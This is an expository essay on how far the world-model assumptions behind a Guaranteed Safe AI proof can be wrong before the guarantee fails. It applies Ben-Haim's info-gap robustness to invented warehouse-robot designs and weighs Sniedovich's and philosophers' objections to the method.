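# How much assumption error can a guaranteed-safe AI design tolerate?

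## What a safety guarantee assumes and how its tolerance for error is measured

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers deliver an AI system with a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and argued that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. Before releasing a model, companies usually have people try to provoke it into misbehaving (red-teaming), then fix the problems this exposes. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. A proof covers every input that its premises allow, including those that nobody tried in testing.

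Some of the premises behind a safety guarantee, however, concern the physical world and can turn out to be false. Brakes may be weaker than specified, or a pedestrian may do something that the designers ruled out. Since hardly any model of the world is exactly right, a user of the guarantee needs to know how wrong its premises can be before it stops holding. For many systems, this tolerance is a number that can be calculated using a decision theory that began in mechanical engineering.

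### World model, specification and verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model can express. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces evidence that others can audit. At best, this evidence is a proof that the system never violates the specification; otherwise, it is a proved upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept estimates that converge on the right bound as computing time grows. Such an estimate can still be wrong when someone relies on it, so the term "safety guarantee" is best reserved for a proof or a proved bound.

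One proposed application is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to refuse any sequence that could help someone produce a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Without the world model, a verifier could still prove claims about the machine's inputs and outputs, such as that it refuses every sequence on a given list. But proving a claim about outcomes, such as that nobody can make a pathogen from what the machine produces, requires a model of what happens after the product leaves the machine.

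The appendix to the paper gives the definition in symbols. Let S be the set of world states, A the system's possible actions and O its possible observations. A policy π is a rule for choosing the system's next action from its past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state, with one distribution if the modeller is sure of the odds and several if not. A specification φ gives each pair of policy and model a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy avoids a collision in that model. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result is in a permitted range, such as 0.999 or above.

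This definition does not refer to the real world. If the modeller replaces m with a different model, φ(π, m) may change even though the machine and its surroundings have not. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on holding AI agents to agreed limits, makes the general point that a proof can connect a system to a model but not the model to the world.

A standard way to narrow the gap is to use a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. If no behaviour in the model leads to harm, then no real behaviour does either. For example, a model might allow pedestrians to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. A proof based on this model covers everyone who walks, including people who never change direction, but not someone running at 5 metres per second. Raising the limit to 10 would cover the runner, but a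 robot that must stay safe against people who might cross the room in half a second may have to stand still. The designer therefore still has to assume that the model is sound, and widening the margin reduces performance.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can be wrong. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Whether anyone can write a good enough model for an AI system that acts in open-ended settings is a separate, contested question. But once an assumption is explicit, researchers can vary it and see when the proof no longer holds.

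### Dynamics, disturbances, specification, implementation

Assumptions about dynamics describe how a system behaves, e.g. how a vehicle responds to steering. Engineers can write these equations by hand where they know or control the operating environment, as they have done for aircraft controllers. For systems that interact with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a machine may have to learn the model from data, and they warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in novel situations. A good average score on held-out data does not rule out such errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of this area, notes that average likelihood or reconstruction error can improve while a safety-relevant decision gets worse. For example, a video model might correctly predict nearly every pixel of a street scene except the few that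 show a child behind a parked car.

A disturbance is an influence that the system does not control and the model does not predict, such as a gust of wind. Designers commonly set a bound on disturbances and require the system to be safe against everything within it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend something similar for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and interpretably. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. The guarantee then depends heavily on which behaviours the designer includes, and the behaviours that need including can change. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and deployment would then invalidate a bound that engineers had measured beforehand.

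Even if the model of the dynamics and the bound on disturbances are correct, the specification may not capture what people care about. In a small example from *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an agent's records can show a payment within budget although the service has charged additional fees, so the owner overspends even though the agent complied with its limit. Broad terms such as "harm" are harder to specify because people disagree about the edge cases, and designers tend to use a proxy that they can measure. A proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it when a capable system optimises for the proxy, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The effect of a flaw in the specification therefore depends partly on how hard the system searches for ways to satisfy the specification.

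Assumptions about implementation concern whether the program running on a chip matches the mathematical object in the proof. A compiler may mistranslate the program, or the processor may deliver its answer too late. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending proof to the hardware itself, with sensors, memory and processors that come with their own guarantees. Ammann raises a more mundane problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme: someone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question and not to another.

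Ammann directs that programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, and expects guarantees to depend more on these assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs. Once proofs are easy to produce, trust in a guarantee depends mainly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people still have to audit. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in funding and now concentrates its applications on cybersecurity, having dropped a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. The change probably makes the world model easier to specify. For translating a program from one language to another with a guarantee, the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues list contains only constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.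 The assumptions about specification and implementation remain just as demanding.

A run-time monitor can also check assumptions during operation by comparing them with observations. If they disagree, a backup controller takes over. The backup is needed because some systems, such as a car on a motorway, can't safely switch off their controller without a replacement. A monitor helps only if it detects the disagreement in time for the backup to act. Until then the design has to withstand the error, so its tolerance is worth measuring even when there is a monitor.

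Error is easier to measure in some assumptions than in others. Friction, delay, wind speed and the rate at which memory corrupts data all have units, so an error in any of them can be given as a percentage, such as 10 per cent. A clause that the designers forgot to include in the specification has no unit, and there is no obvious sense in which one omission is twice as large as another. A method that ranks errors by size will therefore work best for dynamics and disturbances, fairly well for some parts of implementation, and for the specification only where its terms involve quantities.

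### The info-gap model

Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion, developed such a method, called info-gap decision theory. According to the Technion site, it grew out of a theory of mechanical reliability, which dealt with how far an engineer's data and models can be wrong while the design still gives an adequate result. The "gap" is the difference between what a decision maker knows and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) classes this gap as Knightian uncertainty, a term named after the economist Frank Knight for uncertainty that no probability distribution describes.

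Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* lists three elements of an info-gap analysis: a model of the system, a performance requirement and a model of the uncertainty. In Guaranteed Safe AI, the world model corresponds to the system model, and the safety specification corresponds to the performance requirement. The world model can also represent uncertainty by returning a set of distributions, but the verifier then works with one set of fixed size. Info-gap theory adds a way to expand that set.

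The construction starts from a nominal model, written ũ, which is the best estimate on which the design is based. Around it lies a family of sets U(h), one for each value of a number h ≥ 0. This number is the horizon of uncertainty: the size of the deviation from the nominal model under consideration. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, takes a single axiom as basic, namely that the sets are nested:

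U(h) ⊆ U(h′) whenever h ≤ h′.

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which compares three decision methods, describes the same structure. U(0) usually contains only the nominal model. If a robot's nominal braking distance is 2 metres and h is the fractional error, then U(0.1) contains every distance from 1.8 to 2.2 metres, and U(0.5) contains every distance from 1 to 3 metres.

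When several quantities c₁, c₂, … are uncertain, the designer has to decide how their errors compare. A common choice is to let each quantity vary in its own interval, |cᵢ − c̃ᵢ| ≤ sᵢh, with a larger weight sᵢ for quantities the designer trusts less. Another is to confine them jointly to an ellipsoid, which excludes cases where all of them are at their extremes at once. The uncertain quantities can also be whole functions or probability distributions, which is useful when the designer doubts the world model's account of the shape of a response or the frequency of rare events.

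Ben-Haim (2010) stresses that an info-gap model is the entire family of sets, not any single set in it. The family usually has no largest member, so it contains no worst case. It also doesn't assign likelihoods to its members. In the braking example, U(0.5) is just the set of distances between 1 and 3 metres. Treating those distances as equally probable would add information that the model does not contain.

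### Robustness

The robustness of a design, written ĥ ("h-hat"), is the largest h at which the safety requirement still holds for every possibility in U(h). Suppose that the requirement is a limit L on the probability of failure, and let p(u) be the failure probability if the world is as u describes. Then

ĥ(L) = max { h : the largest p(u) for u in U(h) is at most L }.

To calculate ĥ, the designer fixes the policy and the limit L, chooses a value of h, finds the model in U(h) that is worst for this policy, and compares the result with L. If the requirement holds, the designer tries a larger h. Because the sets are nested, the worst case never improves as h grows, so a verifier that can handle one set of models can find ĥ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Ben-Haim notes that algorithms from worst-case analysis often work for this. If the verifier returns only an upper bound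 on the worst case, the calculation underestimates ĥ, which errs on the safe side.

In many simple problems the worst outcome rises in a straight line. Write p̃ for the failure probability that the nominal model predicts and θ for the sensitivity, i.e. the amount that each unit of h adds to the worst case. The worst failure probability at horizon h is then p̃ + θh. Setting this equal to L and solving for h gives

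ĥ = (L − p̃) / θ.

Robustness, ĥ, is thus the margin between the limit and the prediction, divided by the sensitivity, θ. The sensitivity depends on the shape of the sets as well as on the design. In Ben-Haim's linear model, the outcome is a sum of uncertain coefficients multiplied by the designer's settings. With settings of 3 and 4 and equal weights, θ is 3 + 4 = 7 for the interval model and √(3² + 4²) = 5 for the ellipsoid model. The same design with the same margin is therefore 40 per cent more robust under the ellipsoid model. Two values of ĥ are comparable only if they refer to the same family of sets.

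If L equals p̃, the formula's numerator is zero, and so is the robustness. If a developer calculates a failure probability of 0.001 and then promises 0.001, any unfavourable error in the model will make the claim false, however careful the proof. Ben-Haim also sets ĥ to zero when the design misses the requirement even under the nominal model, so a value of zero does not show whether the claim holds under that model.

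The robustness curve plots the robustness, ĥ, against the requirement, and it never rises as the requirement becomes stricter. The same holds where the relation is not a straight line, as in Ben-Haim's example of the Phillips curve, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. He estimates its slope from a covariance and a variance and allows each to be wrong by a fraction h. If the slope may be off by a fraction ρ, the robustness is ρ/(2 + ρ). An analyst who can accept a 100 per cent error in the slope can therefore tolerate errors of a third in the covariance and variance. If the slope must be right to within 10 per cent, both must be right to within about 5 per cent.

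### Two designs compared

Some invented figures will show how this works for a safety guarantee. Suppose that a company must choose between two controllers for a warehouse robot. Design A plans routes that keep it away from people but counts on stopping almost exactly where its model predicts. Design B takes simpler routes and meets people more often, but leaves more room to stop. Let h be the fractional error in the estimated braking distance. For each h, the verifier returns the highest probability of a collision in a year of operation:

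- Design A: 0.001 + 0.02h
- Design B: 0.004 + 0.008h

A is four times as safe if the nominal model is exactly right, but it is also two and a half times as sensitive to error.

Suppose the regulator permits a collision probability of 0.01. The robustness of A is then (0.01 − 0.001)/0.02 = 0.45, and that of B is (0.01 − 0.004)/0.008 = 0.75. The braking distance can be wrong by 45 per cent before A breaks the limit and by 75 per cent before B does, so B is the better choice on this measure, even though its nominal collision probability is higher. If the regulator permits only 0.005, A has a robustness of 0.20 and B has 0.125, so A is the better choice.

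| Limit on collision probability | ĥ of design A | ĥ of design B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.10 | 0 | A |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.125 | A |
| 0.006 | 0.25 | 0.25 | equal |
| 0.010 | 0.45 | 0.75 | B |

The two robustness curves cross at h = 0.25, where both designs have a worst-case collision probability of 0.006. Ben-Haim proves that, in the linear case, two curves cross at a positive robustness exactly when the design with the better nominal prediction is also the more sensitive one. This should be common, since designers often improve nominal predictions by relying more heavily on the model. When it happens, which design is more robust depends on the requirement.

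### Robust satisficing and maximin

The rule that selected B at a limit of 0.01 and A at 0.005 is called robust satisficing. It means setting an acceptable outcome and choosing the design that achieves it over the largest h. "Satisfice" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that meets a minimum requirement instead of searching for the best. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes the rule as a norm of rational choice when probabilities are unavailable. The theory also has a counterpart for favourable surprises, which Ben-Haim (2026) calls opportuneness in *Introduction to Quantitative Info-Gap Decision Theory*. It favours designs for which a small deviation from the nominal model makes a better-than-expected outcome possible.

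Robust satisficing resembles an older rule, maximin (or min-max, when the outcome is a loss), which selects the design with the best worst case over a given set of possibilities. To apply maximin, the company must first decide how wrong the braking distance could be. If it settles on h = 0.2, the worst case is 0.005 for A and 0.0056 for B, so maximin selects A. It selects A whatever the regulator's limit is, because the calculation doesn't use the limit. At a limit of 0.01, robust satisficing selects B instead. Both designs satisfy that limit throughout the assumed range, but if the range turned out to be too small, B would still satisfy the limit at much larger errors than A would.

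Maximin needs a bound on the error, while robust satisficing needs a limit on the acceptable risk. The maximin choice changes from A to B when the assumed bound passes 0.25, and the robust-satisficing choice changes when the limit passes 0.006. Ben-Haim argues for robust satisficing because people under severe uncertainty often know what outcome they require but have no reliable idea of the largest possible error. This fits safety regulation reasonably well, since the limit tends to come from outside; Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the acceptable risk. The argument fits less well where physics provides a trustworthy bound, such as the braking distance on the slipperiest floor in a building, because an engineer who knows that bound has every reason to use it.

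Sometimes neither design can meet the limit over the whole assumed range. With a bound of 0.4 and a limit of 0.005, maximin selects B, whose worst case is 0.0072 against 0.009 for A. Robust satisficing selects A, which stays within the limit up to an error of 20 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for B. Ben-Haim defends the equivalent of A, arguing that it delivers the required outcome over a wider range of contingencies. Someone who cares how far the probability exceeds the limit might well prefer B. Ben-Haim concedes that the choice between the rules depends on the analyst's priorities. It remains disputed whether robust satisficing is distinct from maximin or the same rule under another description.

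### Tolerable error and likely error

A robustness of 0.75 means that the design can tolerate an error of 75 per cent in the braking distance. The actual error could be 2 per cent or 200 per cent, and Ben-Haim states explicitly that the robustness calculation does not estimate it.

His own data show how far apart the two can be. In the United States, the slope of the Phillips curve was about −0.87 between 1961 and 1967, meaning that each additional percentage point of unemployment went with 0.87 points less inflation. Between 1980 and 1983 the slope was −3.34, nearly four times as steep. An economist in 1967 might have correctly shown that a policy would still work if the slope doubled, and might have thought this a generous margin. By 1980 the slope was far outside that margin.

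Anyone who uses ĥ to judge whether a system is safe therefore needs separate evidence about the errors that occur in practice, from measurements, physical limits or the record of similar systems. In the warehouse, an engineer could measure the robot's braking distance on a wet floor. If water adds 50 per cent to the distance, the worst-case collision probability is 0.011 for design A and 0.008 for design B, so only B meets the limit of 0.01. If spilled oil doubles the distance, the probabilities are 0.021 and 0.012, both above the limit, and the company needs a different design or a way to keep the robot off oily floors.

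## Objections to info-gap robustness and the replies

The most persistent critic of info-gap theory is Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, who began a campaign against its use in Australia at the end of 2006. His main complaint, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, is that Ben-Haim offers the theory for severe uncertainty, where the nominal model may be no better than a rumour, but calculates robustness from that model. Philosophers and ecologists have added objections about units, probability and how much robustness is enough. Some of the objections are weaker when the theory is applied to safety guarantees, because their nominal models often come from measurement.

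### Maximin and the radius of stability

In the 2006 edition of his book on the theory, Ben-Haim called it "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, quotes this claim and proves that info-gap robustness is a case of maximin, the rule that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. A later version of the proof, which Sniedovich (2008) gives in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model*, treats h as something that the designer chooses along with the design. An imaginary opponent, "Nature", then picks the worst possibility u in U(h). The payoff is

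g(design, h, u) = h if the requirement holds under u, and −∞ if it does not,

and the designer looks for the pair of design and h with the best worst-case payoff. The penalty of minus infinity rules out every pair for which the requirement fails anywhere in U(h). The best payoff that a design can earn is therefore its robustness, ĥ.

The two warehouse controllers show that this works. With a limit of 0.01 on the collision probability, design B with h = 0.75 has a payoff of 0.75. Raising h to 0.76 puts the worst-case collision probability just above the limit, and the payoff drops to minus infinity. Design A's highest payoff is 0.45. Maximin over pairs therefore selects B at 0.75, the same design and number that robust satisficing gave.

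Sniedovich also argues that ĥ is a new name for an older measure, the radius of stability. That radius is the distance from a system's nominal state to the nearest state in which some property breaks down. ĥ is the largest deviation at which nothing breaks down, so both mark the same boundary. *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) collects uses of the term from 1957 onwards, starting with an astronomer who used it for the distance beyond which external forces sweep stars away. Numerical analysts were using it by 1962, and control engineers later adopted it for the smallest disturbance that makes a system unstable. Sniedovich wrote the review after reviving his campaign at the end of 2021, partly because Ben-Haim had disputed the link with maximin in a 2019 chapter without mentioning the radius of stability.

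In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, Ben-Haim (2011) distinguishes between describing a choice and making one. Ben-Haim accepts that a modeller can describe any robust-satisficing choice as a maximin choice by supposing that the decision maker believes in a suitable bound on the error. Someone who chose B at a limit of 0.01 behaved like a maximiner who thought the braking distance could be wrong by 75 per cent. A modeller can also describe a maximin choice as robust satisficing by supposing a suitable limit. But real decision makers can't adjust their beliefs to fit. A company that thinks the error could reach 40 per cent and needs a collision probability of no more than 0.005 would choose B under maximin and A under robust satisficing. Ben-Haim argues that the two rules are different because they can give different answers to a person with the same beliefs.

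Sniedovich answers that this compares robust satisficing with only one maximin model, in which h is fixed in advance and the limit does not appear. Wald's rule does not require the modeller to fix h. He argues that a difference from this one model does not show that robust satisficing differs from every maximin model.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics. His construction covers every info-gap problem and reproduces both the choice and the value of ĥ, without assuming that anyone has a belief about the largest error. Ben-Haim's observation still holds as a point about two ways of using maximin, because an analyst can start from a bound on the error or from a limit on the loss. Ben-Haim links the bound to a question about the world and the limit to a question about how vulnerable the analyst's knowledge is. That difference matters in practice, but it doesn't make info-gap theory radically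 new.

A developer of a safety guarantee loses little by conceding the equivalence and can then use more than sixty years of work on stability radii. Sniedovich objects to applying maximin around a single estimate, not to maximin itself.

### Failures far from the estimate

Suppose a parameter lies somewhere between 0 and 100 and the best estimate is 10. Let U(h) contain every value within h of the estimate, so that a design's robustness is the distance from the estimate to its nearest failure. Design C meets the safety requirement everywhere except between 12 and 13, so its robustness is 2. Design D meets it only between 5 and 15, so its robustness is 5. D ranks higher under info-gap theory, although C meets the requirement on 99 per cent of the range and D on only 10 per cent.

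The size of the range also makes no difference to robustness. If the parameter could be anywhere between 0 and 10,000, C would work on 99.99 per cent of the range and D on 0.1 per cent, but their robustness would still be 2 and 5. Sniedovich proves that, in general, ĥ stays the same however large the range becomes, provided that the range extends at least slightly beyond the largest safe set. He concludes that the analysis is local, because it examines only the neighbourhood of the estimate.

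Ben-Haim denies this because the sets usually grow without limit as h increases. The sets in this example do grow, with U(50) reaching up to 60 and U(90) covering the entire range. But the calculation for C ends just beyond h = 2, because every larger set also contains the failure there, so what happens at 20 or 90 cannot change the result. Without a largest set, robustness has no upper limit, and a design that never failed would have infinite robustness. However, ĥ still depends on nothing beyond the nearest failure, so the reply does not answer the objection.

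The ranking also depends on where the estimate lies, as this table shows for the same two designs.

| Estimate | ĥ of design C | ĥ of design D | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 3 | C |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | D |
| 20 | 7 | 0 | C |
| 50 | 37 | 0 | C |

D is more robust only for estimates between 8.5 and 14. An engineer who started from 8 instead of 10 would have chosen C, even though a difference of 2 is well within the error that D can supposedly tolerate. Sniedovich makes the same point with an investment example. An investor splits a sum between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the estimated values of the assets are 16 and 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60 per cent into the first and has a robustness of about 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust portfolio is an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1. The investor has no good reason to trust either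 portfolio without a good reason to trust the estimates behind it.

He allows that data and experience can sometimes justify an estimate. But the uncertainty is then not severe, so Ben-Haim cannot claim both that the theory is for severe uncertainty and that its results are reliable. A stronger case for starting from the estimate weakens the case for needing the theory. This objection is hard to answer for the theory as Ben-Haim presents it, because he recommends it specifically for situations in which the best models and data are highly uncertain.

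Developers of guaranteed-safe systems can accept the point. If tests show that the parameter is within 4 of the estimate, only D meets the requirement at every value that could occur. Only D then has a guarantee, and how well C performs at 60 or 90 is irrelevant. If the developers have no such evidence, perhaps because the parameter describes how people will respond to a new kind of machine, D's robustness of 5 gives them no reason to prefer it.

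Jan Sprenger, a philosopher of science, takes a middle position. Sniedovich reproduces some of his work in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). Sprenger agrees that a single model can be badly biased and that starting from it gives it a status it may not deserve, but he holds that local methods are often the only ones available and can have advantages. He is more doubtful about using them for non-linear systems such as the climate, where the region in which an action works can have an awkward shape and robustness can be misleading. Design C is a small example because its safe region has a hole close to the estimate.

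### Units and the shape of the sets

When several quantities are uncertain, the choice of units can decide which design is more robust. Suppose that a mobile robot's reaction delay and position are both uncertain. Design E is safe if the delay is within 0.4 seconds of its estimate and the position is within 3 metres. Design F can tolerate errors of 0.6 seconds and 0.5 metres. If U(h) allows each error to be as large as h in its own unit, E has a robustness of 0.4 and F has 0.5, so F is the better choice. If the engineer records the delay in milliseconds instead, position becomes the tighter constraint for both designs. E then has a robustness of 3 and F still has 0.5, so E is the better choice, although neither design has changed.

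Expressing each error as a fraction of its estimate removes the units, but it treats a 10 per cent error in the delay as equivalent to a 10 per cent error in the position, when one might happen every day and the other almost never. Sprenger similarly objects that the choice of a metric, such as fractional deviation, is likely to affect the outcome, and that even the standard texts often don't discuss this choice.

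The weights in Ben-Haim's sets partly answer this objection. An engineer can use them to divide each error by the typical error found in tests, so that h is measured in multiples of that typical error.

| How the engineer scales the errors | ĥ of design E | ĥ of design F | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds and metres | 0.4 | 0.5 | F |
| Milliseconds and metres | 3 | 0.5 | E |
| Typical errors of 0.2 seconds and 0.1 metres | 2 | 3 | F |
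| Typical errors of 0.2 seconds and 1 metre | 2 | 0.5 | E |

The last two rows also disagree, but reasonably so, because F needs an accurate position sensor and is the better design only if the robot has one. Scaling by typical errors therefore makes the ranking depend on a fact about the robot rather than on a convention. But the engineer must then already know something about how large the errors usually are, and info-gap theory was supposed to work without that knowledge.

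A related difficulty is deciding how much robustness is enough. Ben-Haim calls this a value judgement, which the theory supports but doesn't make. An obvious way to make it is to ask whether errors larger than ĥ are plausible. In *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory* (2013), the ecological modellers Hayes, Barry and colleagues object that users of the theory invoke plausibility "in an ad hoc manner", although it is incompatible with the theory's core premise (passage reproduced on Sniedovich's site, in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, 2013). If the analyst has no idea which errors are likely, no value of ĥ can be reassuringly large.

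They ask users to explain why the method should give useful answers in their particular situation, instead of merely asserting that it handles severe and unbounded uncertainty. They do not conclude that nobody should use it. For the warehouse robot, the wet-floor braking test would be a reasonable start to such an explanation, because it lets others inspect any judgement about plausibility.

### Robustness and the probability of success

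Because ĥ contains no probabilities, the common assumption that a more robust design is more likely to succeed needs an argument. Ben-Haim gives three "proxy theorems", each with conditions under which the more robust of two designs is also more likely to meet the requirement. When one of them applies, a designer can pick the design with the better chance of success without knowing the probability distribution.

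The warehouse controllers are the simplest case. With the limit set at 0.01, A meets it as long as the braking distance exceeds its estimate by no more than 45 per cent, and B meets it up to 75 per cent. B therefore meets the limit at every braking distance at which A does, so B is at least as likely as A to meet it, whatever the probability distribution of braking distances.

This reasoning has three conditions. The uncertainty must be expressible as a single number, the loss must only rise or only fall as that number increases, and the probability distribution and the info-gap sets must not depend on which design the company chooses. The last condition could easily fail. Controller B encounters people more often, and if it brakes more often as a result, its brakes may wear faster. Long braking distances would then be more common with B than with A, and B's greater robustness would no longer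 establish that it is more likely to meet the limit.

The most general theorem replaces this last condition with a weaker one, which Ben-Haim calls coherence. When the loss rises with an uncertain number q, each design has a largest value of q, called q*, at which it still meets the requirement. One of the two designs is more likely to have q at or below its q*. Coherence requires that the same design also has the larger gap between q* and the upper edge of U(h), both when h equals its own robustness and when h equals the other design's. Roughly, the sets must shift or widen with the choice of design in a way that matches the real distribution. Ben-Haim proves that, given the other conditions and sets that grow smoothly, coherence is necessary and sufficient for the two rankings to agree.

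The remaining theorem covers distributions that become identical after rescaling, as all normal distributions do once the analyst subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The analyst must build the sets with the right rescaling but does not need to know which family the distribution belongs to.

Ben-Haim also gives an example of incoherence, which can be illustrated with specific numbers. Suppose that the loss must not exceed 1 and follows an exponential distribution, in which large losses become rarer as a design setting r increases. The probability of success is 1 − e^(−r). The analyst wrongly thinks that a higher r makes the loss more variable and uses sets that run from 0 to rh, so the robustness, which is the largest h that keeps the loss within 1, is 1/r. Raising r from 1 to 2 lowers the robustness from 1 to 0.5 but raises the probability of success from 63 to 86 per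 cent, so maximising robustness would lead the analyst to choose the worse design.

Designs C and D break the condition that the loss moves in only one direction, since C fails in the middle of its range and D fails on both sides. Which of them is more likely to succeed depends on how good the estimate is. Suppose the true value is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance w of 10. For w = 4, C fails with probability 1/8 and D never fails. For w = 10, C fails with probability 1/20 and D with probability 1/2. At w = 5.5, each fails with probability 1/11. Info-gap theory picks D whether w is above or below 5.5, although D is more likely to succeed than C only when w is below 5.5.

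Ben-Haim shows that when an outcome must stay between an upper and a lower limit, robustness is usually not a proxy for the probability of success, because moving the outcome away from one limit moves it towards the other. He advises analysts to decide which direction of error matters more and to set a target on that side only. This is sensible for a central bank, but it would not help the designer of an automatic insulin pump, because high and low blood sugar are both dangerous to the patient.

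The restriction to a single uncertain number is less serious than it appears. Ben-Haim points out that an analyst can combine many uncertain quantities into one, such as the returns on several assets into an investor's total consumption. A robot designer could likewise combine errors in braking, sensing and delay into a single stopping position. But the distribution of stopping positions depends on the controller, so the simplest theorem no longer applies. The designer then needs to establish coherence or find the right rescaling.

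It is not obvious how anyone could choose a coherent set without knowing the distribution. Ben-Haim answers that agents whose sets happen to be coherent tend to survive, so trial and error can lead to suitable sets even if nobody understands why. That may be true of foraging animals and of investors who make many small decisions, but it is little help to a developer whose system could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails.

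Even when a proxy theorem applies, it only ranks the designs. Ben-Haim notes that the probability of success remains unknown and might be very small. A regulator who wants the probability of a collision to be below 0.01 needs a bound on that probability, which no proxy theorem provides.

### Robust satisficing as a norm of rational choice

Schwartz and colleagues make the broadest claim for the approach. They argue that when people cannot assign meaningful probabilities, trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive, and that a rational person should instead seek a good enough outcome "under the widest set of circumstances".

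In a review of their article, *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich observes that this phrase does not describe what an info-gap analysis calculates. Design C produces a good enough outcome in the widest set of circumstances, in the ordinary sense of those words, but ĥ selects D. Even if the norm is attractive, that does not justify a measure that can violate it. He adds that operations researchers have had a criterion that does count acceptable outcomes since Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed one in 1972.

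Counting futures raises its own problem, which the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine in *Tough enough?* (2022). They discuss robust satisficing as practised by researchers at the RAND Corporation, rather than info-gap theory. RAND analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for a policy that performs reasonably well in most of them. One study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies used 1,611 combinations of assumptions. But to say that a policy works in "more" futures than another, the analyst must decide how much each future counts. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the 1972 criterion gives the same result as treating every outcome as equally probable and valuing acceptable outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0. An analyst who applies it after denying that any probabilities were available has therefore, in effect, used equal ones.

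Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply available to analysts who compare probability distributions instead of futures. Some philosophers think that incomplete evidence supports no single distribution, even for an ideally rational person. On that view, none of the distributions under consideration is the true one, so the weight given to each is not a probability of its being true. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive readers will find this reply. They think the charge of relying on hidden probabilities is harder to answer when the possibilities are states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. The possible values of a braking distance or a reaction delay are possibilities of this kind.

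Info-gap robustness avoids the charge because it measures a distance, not a share of the possibilities. It ranks D above C without giving any weight to the rest of the range, which is also why it is local. An analyst can cite the 99 per cent of values at which C works as a reason to call C the safer design only if they say how much those values count.

Mogensen and Thorstad are more favourable to the other half of the norm, which is to aim for an acceptable result instead of the best one. They compare probability distributions to voters and options to candidates. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If each person votes only for a favourite, the mixture wins. If someone adds a second, slightly different mixture and the 60 per cent divide evenly between the two, the tax wins with 40 per cent against 30 for each mixture.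 Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one mixture would also vote for the other, and the tax would not win merely because the vote had split.

The same thing can happen when a company compares controllers. A rule that counts how often each controller is the best could switch to a rival because a developer submitted two nearly identical versions of the leading design, while a rule that checks only whether each controller is acceptable would not. ĥ shares this advantage because a design's robustness does not depend on which others are available. Mogensen and Thorstad also suggest treating robust acceptability only as a necessary condition. If several options satisfy it, the decision maker can use other criteria to choose among them and can avoid an option that is worse than another in every respect.

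The main rivals to the norm treat C and D as follows.

| Rule | What it needs | Choice between C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Info-gap robust satisficing | An estimate, a measure of distance and a limit | D |
| Maximin over the whole range | The range and the loss at each value | A tie, if all failures are equally bad |
| Largest share of acceptable values | The range and a way to weight it | C, if all values count equally |
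| Bayesian expected utility | A probability distribution and the value of each outcome | Depends on the distribution |

Sniedovich recommends robust optimisation over the whole range instead of a local analysis, but this does not by itself favour C. Both designs fail somewhere between 0 and 100, so their worst cases are equally bad unless one failure is more harmful. To prefer C, the analyst has to consider how much of the range is safe, not only the worst case.

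In a Bayesian expected-utility analysis, the analyst assigns a probability to each value of the parameter, multiplies it by how good or bad the outcome would be, and chooses the design with the highest total. This method takes account of distant failures, does not depend on the parameter's units, and distinguishes a minor collision from a fatal one. For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome recommends making the best probability estimates possible and maximising expected value, even when the evidence does not fix the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad explain that many analysts resist this advice because a policy that is best according to one person's estimate may be disastrous according to other distributions that the evidence allows.

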